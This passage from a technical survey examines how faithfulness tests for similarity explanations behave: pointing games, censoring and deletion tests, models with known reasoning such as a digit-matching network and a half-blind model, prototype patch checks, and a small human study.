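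Unlike methods that score pairs, methods that score single parts get worse as the caption names more objects, because they don't record the pairings. Among the methods that score pairs, Moeller and colleagues' method beats FIxLIP on this test whenever the caption names more than one object, but FIxLIP does better on the insertion and deletion test.

Baniecki and colleagues say a random explanation scores 0.25, which is right if all its values are positive. If half of its values were negative, it would score about 0.5, because half of the values for mismatched pairs would count as correct. The methods that assign values to pairs score well above both figures.

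A high score is evidence of faithfulness only if the model itself matches each word with its object. A faithful explanation should include the match between "doll" and "dollar", for example, but the pointing game would count it as an error. With four objects, FIxLIP scored 0.85 for CLIP and 0.89 for the newer SigLIP-2, perhaps because SigLIP-2 matches words and objects more cleanly.

Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) reused the game in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*. Their method turns any heat map into a table of pairs. It masks different sets of words in the caption, redraws the heat map each time and uses Shapley's formula to calculate how much each word changes each patch's score. Applying it to attention-based maps raised the four-object score on the larger CLIP model from 0.25 to 0.90, compared with 0.79 for FIxLIP and 0.86 for Moeller and colleagues' method.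 On MetaCLIP-2, a bigger and newer model, it tied with Moeller and colleagues' method at 0.86.

This shows that heat maps contain information about pairings once the caption can vary, but not that the new tables predict the model's scores better than FIxLIP's do. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli also applied their method to language models, where they say a rigorous comparison would need faithfulness measures such as insertion and deletion curves for token pairs.

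### Whether different kinds of input avoid the shared fill

Two sentences full of mask tokens have the same problem as two grey pictures. Even uncensored sentences share some content unrelated to their meaning. Vasileiou and Eberle found that, in the BERT model that averages its tokens, the strongest positive matches were between the markers at the ends of the two sentences, ahead of those between nouns. These markers normally stay in place when a tester censors the words, so they make up a larger share of what remains.

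Two identical blank pictures would score 1, but a grey image and an empty caption have no such obvious resemblance, so the problem should be smaller for CLIP. Baniecki and colleagues' curves support this, since the fully masked image and caption score well below the original pair. This score also stays about the same for captions of different lengths, so hiding more words doesn't by itself create more similarity.

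But the blank pair isn't neutral either, because some partly masked pairs scored lower than the fully masked one. In one example, the caption still mentioned a man and a smiling child, but the mask covered their faces in the picture. CLIP can therefore score a blank image and an empty caption as more similar than a real picture and words that don't fit it. None of these experiments included the control with mismatched pairs, which here would mean masking photographs paired with unrelated captions.

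This matters for Moeller and colleagues, who assume that any pair with a blank input scores close to 0. The entries in their table add up to the model's score only if this is true. Suppose the real pair scores 0.30, the black image with the real caption 0.18, the real image with the empty caption 0.17, and the two blanks 0.20. The entries then add up to 0.15, half the real pair's score.

The assumption is even less safe when both inputs are of the same kind. Moeller and colleagues also use their method to compare two images or two captions. If the same black image is the reference for both images, the two references score 1 together. If the real images score 0.80 together and 0.30 each with the black one, the table adds up to 0.80 − 0.30 − 0.30 + 1, or 1.20 instead of 0.80. For text, Opitz and colleagues describe a version of the method whose entries always add up to exactly the score, but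 it requires fine-tuning the model first, so it can't explain an existing model as it stands.

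## Checking the test on models whose reasoning is known

The censoring test ranks explanations by how much similarity they preserve. To check whether it ranks them correctly, we need a model whose true reasons we already know, and we don't know them for ordinary networks. Researchers have therefore trained networks to follow a simple rule, or built networks that can't use part of their input.

### How BiLRP divides a score

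One such experiment tested BiLRP, the method that attributed the similarity between COVID-19 scans to printed text. BiLRP builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older method that passes one output backwards through a network. At each layer, LRP divides the output among that layer's inputs according to how much each contributed.

BiLRP applies LRP to both inputs and handles each position in the embeddings separately. Suppose the first number in the query's embedding is 3, and LRP attributes 2 of it to the dog and 1 to the grass. In the retrieved picture the first number is 2, all of it from the dog. The product is 6, and BiLRP gives 2 × 2 = 4 to the pair of dogs and 1 × 2 = 2 to the query's grass paired with the retrieved dog. It then adds up the results for all positions:

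$$\text{BiLRP}(x,y)=\sum_k \text{LRP}(\phi_k(x))\otimes\text{LRP}(\phi_k(y))$$

Here $\phi_k(x)$ is the *k*th number in the embedding of *x*, and ⊗ multiplies every share in one list by every share in the other. If LRP loses nothing in its backward pass, the pair scores add up to the dot product. The full table has an entry for every pair of pixels, so Kauffmann and colleagues pooled the pixels into patches and left entries close to zero out of their pictures.

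### A network that counts matching digits

Eberle and colleagues wrote a rule that counts the matches between two sequences of six digits, so the true explanation of any score is the list of matches. They then trained a small network to reproduce the rule. The network received each digit as a list of ten numbers and had two hidden layers of 100 units and an embedding of 50 numbers. After training, the dot product of two embeddings almost exactly equalled the number of matches. Since the network and the rule gave the same answers, the researchers reasoned that they should have the same explanations.

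They compared BiLRP with three simpler ways to score a pair of input features. "Saliency" multiplies the two features and squares the result, so it doesn't depend on the model. "Curvature" squares the score's second derivative with respect to the two features. The third was Hessian × Product, which Vasileiou and Eberle also tested on sentences. Each method produced a six-by-six table of scores for pairs of digits, and the researchers measured its cosine similarity to the true table, averaged over many examples. BiLRP matched the true tables best. Hessian × Product came second, although it produced some negative scores that had no basis in the rule. Saliency and Curvature did much worse.

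BiLRP outperforms Hessian × Product because of a setting called γ, which gives positive contributions extra weight during the backward pass. With γ at zero, the two methods are identical. Eberle and colleagues could tune γ only because they knew the correct explanations. They tried a range of values, and a small positive one matched those explanations best.

We can work out how the censoring test would do on the rule itself. For example, the sequences 471281 and 473563 share a 4 and a 7, so they score 2. We censor a digit by replacing it with 0 in the first sequence and with 9 in the second, so that the replacements match nothing.

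| Pairs in the explanation | Agreement with the true table | Score after censoring |
|---|---|---|
| 4 with 4, 7 with 7 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 4 with 7, 7 with 4 | 0.00 | 2 |
| Every digit with every digit | 0.24 | 2 |
| 4 with 4 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 1 with 3, 2 with 5 | 0.00 | 0 |

The test catches an explanation that names the wrong digits or misses a match, but not one that pairs the right digits wrongly or includes everything. It ranks "4 with 4", which is true but incomplete, below two explanations that are mostly or entirely false. Limiting explanations to two digits per sequence would rule out the one that includes everything. Comparing named pairs with crossed pairs would expose the wrong pairing by giving −2 instead of 2.

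The choice of what replaces the censored digits matters here too. Using 0 in both sequences would create at least four false matches. Blanking the digits would give the network inputs that never appeared in training, and the rule has no correct answer for a blank.

Eberle and colleagues didn't run a censoring test, so their experiment can't show whether one would have ranked the four methods correctly. The closest evidence comes from the sentence-similarity experiments with BERT-style models. BiLRP came first both when the methods were checked against the list of shared nouns and when words were restored in order of importance. The next two methods, Hessian × Product and direct comparison of embeddings, swapped places on two of the four models. This supports tests that keep the highlighted parts, but only mildly, because the noun-counting network wasn't one of those four models.

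### A model that ignores half of the picture

Hamilton and colleagues built a model with a known blind spot. It averages the grid cells of each picture and compares the averages by cosine similarity, but first it sets the left half of the retrieved picture's grid to zero:

$$d(x,y)=\cos\big(\text{avg}(x),\ \text{avg}(y\odot M)\big)$$

*M* is 0 for cells on the left and 1 for cells on the right, and ⊙ multiplies cell by cell. The left-hand cells can't affect the score, so an explanation that highlights them is wrong.

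Grad-CAM highlights cells in the left half of the image, even though the model ignores them. It computes the similarity score's sensitivity to each feature in each cell, averages these sensitivities over the whole grid, and multiplies the average by what each cell contains. If the model used a dot product instead of the cosine, the sensitivity would be the same in every right-hand cell and zero in every left-hand one. The average would then be half the right-hand value, and Grad-CAM would highlight a dog on the left as strongly as an identical dog on the right. Kernel SAM and IG SAM, which don't average the sensitivities over the grid, correctly gave the left half zero.

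To see whether censoring would reveal the error, suppose the left half of the retrieved picture has two patches of dog and two of road, and the right half has two of dog and two of grass. The query, which is never censored, has two patches of dog, one of grass and one of car. Each patch adds 1 to its own feature, and a grey patch adds 1 to a grey feature. The uncensored score is 0.87.

| Region | Patches | Kept, featureless fill | Kept, grey fill | Removed, grey fill |
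|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right dog | 2 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Both dogs | 4 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Half of each dog | 2 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| Left dog | 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.87 |

A map that covers both dogs scores exactly the same as the correct map, because keeping useless patches doesn't lower the score. Removing the whole region doesn't reveal the error either, since removing both dogs has the same effect as removing only the right one.

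Limiting the map to two patches helps with a grey fill but not with a featureless one. Grad-CAM can't tell the two dogs apart, so it might keep half of each. With a grey fill, its score then drops to 0.26, compared with 0.58 for the correct map. With a featureless fill, it stays at 0.82, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on how much of the dog is left. Removing two patches distinguishes the maps with either fill. With the featureless fill, the score is 0.73 when half of each dog is removed and 0.41 when the right dog is removed.

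A tester can also trim the region by removing one piece at a time from the censored picture and leaving it out for good if the score doesn't fall. With the grey fill, removing the left dog leaves the score at 0.58, and removing the right dog lowers it to 0.

On Pascal VOC, the test that blurs the highlighted pixels ranked Grad-CAM below IG SAM on all four networks. On DenseNet121, for example, blurring lowered the similarity by 0.12 with Grad-CAM's map and by 0.20 with IG SAM's. This doesn't show that the test detected the same flaw, because those networks weight all their cells equally, so averaging the sensitivities does no harm. Grad-CAM probably ranked lower because it measures sensitivity only at the original picture, while IG SAM averages it along a path from a blurred version.

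The half-ignoring model is also an imperfect ground truth, because it ignores cells rather than pixels. Each cell in a deep network depends on a wide area of the picture, so pixels on the left can still affect cells on the right.

### Patches said to match a stored example

The difference between cells and pixels causes real trouble in prototype-based classifiers. These models store parts of training pictures, called prototypes, and classify a new picture by its similarity to them. In a model called ProtoTree, the similarity between a cell's numbers $f_u$ and a prototype's numbers *r* is

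$$s_u=e^{-\|f_u-r\|^2}$$

which is 1 for a perfect match. The cell with the highest similarity supplies the score, so we know exactly which cell the model used. To explain the score, ProtoTree and a similar model called ProtoPNet show a patch of the new picture beside a patch of the training picture. They find each patch by enlarging the grid of similarities to the size of the picture, which assumes that a cell depends only on the pixels beneath it.

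Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* by deleting the highlighted pixels and recomputing the similarity at the same cell. In one picture, deleting the 1% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest cut the similarity to 2% of its original value. With PRP, a version of LRP made for prototypes, deleting 0.5% of the pixels produced the same drop. Deleting the pixels chosen by the enlarged grid had almost no effect.

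That picture is an extreme case. The table shows how much of the similarity remained in test pictures, averaged over deletions of up to 2% of the picture, for the models built on ResNet50. (These are the published areas under the curve, divided by the largest possible area.)

| Model and pictures | Enlarged grid | SmoothGrad | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, birds | 71% | 66% | 60.5% |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 88% | 70.5% | 68% |
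| ProtoTree, birds | 95% | 82% | 65% |
| ProtoTree, cars | 90.5% | 84% | 71% |

The enlarged grid did worst in every case. The gap was smallest for ProtoPNet's bird pictures, which the researchers had cropped closely around the bird, so even a badly placed patch was likely to land on something relevant. The study didn't include random patches, which would have shown how much damage any deletion does.

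The poor maps also made ProtoTree look biased. According to the enlarged grid, 35.4% of its bird prototypes and 51.9% of the matching patches in test pictures lay almost entirely in the background. With PRP, both figures were 0.5%. A user who trusted the original patches might have rejected the classifier for a fault in its explanations. The opposite mistake is also possible. Xu-Darme and colleagues cite earlier work in which ProtoPNet relied on an irrelevant feature that its patches did not show.

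This is good evidence that a deletion test can expose a wrong explanation, but weaker evidence that a test that keeps only the highlighted region can. The researchers censored no more than 2% of each picture to avoid giving the network unfamiliar pictures, and keeping only a patch of that size would mean censoring the other 98%.

### People guessing what the model chose

If an explanation describes a model well, it might help people predict what the model will do. Plummer and colleagues tested this by showing people a picture A and two others, B and C, and asking which of the two the model had scored as the better match for A. Seven separate groups saw different explanations. Some saw heat maps made with RISE, and some saw an attribute, such as "striped", that the researchers' own method, SANE, had chosen as the best explanation of the match.

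| What people saw | Correct, fashion | Correct, animals |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures only | 66.0% | 42.0% |
| Random heat maps | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| RISE heat maps | 56.7% | 53.8% |
| Most likely attribute | 62.5% | 53.1% |
| SANE attribute | 68.9% | 61.3% |
| Random heat maps and SANE attribute | 65.8% | 59.2% |
| RISE heat maps and SANE attribute | 70.0% | 52.5% |

RISE had the best insertion and deletion scores of the four heat-map methods on the fashion pictures. The people who saw its maps all said the maps had helped, but they guessed worse than people who saw no explanation. Plummer and colleagues suggest that people misread why the maps highlighted particular regions. A heat map can correctly highlight a dress without showing whether its colour or its cut mattered.

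The automatic measure and the people agreed better on attributes. To measure the effect of removing an attribute, the researchers swapped the picture for similar ones that lacked it. Removing the attribute SANE chose lowered the similarity by 11.8% for fashion and 24.1% for animals, compared with 6.3% and 8.5% for a random attribute. People also guessed better with SANE's attributes than with the most likely attributes, on both kinds of picture.

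The study was too small to settle much. Its 59 participants answered ten questions each, which gave about 84 answers per group. Even if all 84 concerned the same kind of picture, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points. Random heat maps contain no information about the model, but accuracy on animals was eight points higher with them than without. RISE was also the only heat-map method that people tried, so the results can't show whether insertion and deletion rank such methods by how useful people would find them.

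A larger study also would not show directly whether the censoring test is right. An explanation can be faithful but hard to use, and Jacovi and Goldberg's example of highlighted punctuation shows that a useful one can be false.

### Why the criteria disagree

Shanklin and colleagues offer a different answer, which is that there may be no single correct ranking to find. They describe a test of faithfulness by three choices:

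$$\text{Faith}(e)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\big[\ell(\omega)\big]$$

The comparison, ν, determines which altered inputs the tester compares with the original when testing explanation *e*. The assessment, ℓ, determines what counts as a good response from the model. The aggregation, 𝒜, combines the assessments into one number, usually by averaging.

They fit eight published criteria into this scheme and sort them into three groups. Correspondence criteria test whether an explanation's scores predict how the output changes. Dependence criteria test whether disturbing the highlighted parts changes the output. The third group, retained support and invariance, tests whether the highlighted parts keep the output high, or whether disturbing the other parts leaves it unchanged.

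The censoring test belongs to the third group, along with sufficiency and insertion. It reduces each pair of inputs to its highlighted regions and measures the similarity that remains, with higher similarity being better. Each pair gives a single score, and Hamilton and colleagues average the scores over all pairs. An insertion curve differs only in repeating the comparison with highlighted regions of many sizes.

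An example from the paper shows how far the groups can disagree. A model with four features gives the full input a score of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations each score every feature, and the table lists the two features each explanation scores highest.

| Top two features | Score when only these are kept | Fall when these are removed | Error in predicting single removals |
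|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 14 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 | 15 | 25.5 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 19 | 28 |

Each explanation does better on one criterion. Features 2 and 3 would score best on the censoring test, although removing feature 1 does by far the most damage. Feature 1 contributes little without the others, so keeping only features 1 and 2 preserves just 1 of the 20 points.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreements come from ambiguity in what a highlighted region means, not from errors of measurement. Highlighting can mean that the model needs these parts or that these parts are enough, and each criterion tests a different reading. If they are right, we can't use a model with known reasoning to show that keeping the region is a better test than removing it, but we can still use one to show that a test doesn't measure what it is meant to, as when the censoring test accepts wrongly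 paired digits.

The scheme also shows which refinements can change a ranking. It treats two criteria as the same if, for any given input, one is a rescaled or shifted version of the other. Dividing by the available range or subtracting the score of a random region therefore can't change which of two equally large regions wins on a particular pair, but these steps matter for averaging over pairs and for judging whether the winner is any good. Penalising scores that rise above the original can change the winner. So can subtracting the scores with only one part visible, because those scores depend on the explanation.

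Shanklin and colleagues show how a particular use can guide the choice of criterion, using the example of the notice that American lenders must send to rejected applicants, giving the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley's method splits the 4 equally, assigning 2 to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons would list missed payments and recent applications. But correcting either unlisted problem would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed one. Someone trying to stop a face verification system from accepting two strangers also wants to know what a change would do, and would learn more from removing regions than from keeping them.

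Shanklin and colleagues say that the criteria share one standard of accuracy, which is how the model's output responds to different inputs. But their scheme admits only criteria of that kind, so the agreement partly results from the scheme itself, which weakens their argument. They acknowledge that someone could instead require an explanation to follow the model's internal computation. None of the eight criteria could test for that. For example, they couldn't distinguish the two models described earlier, which always give the same answer but check the dogs and the grass in opposite orders.
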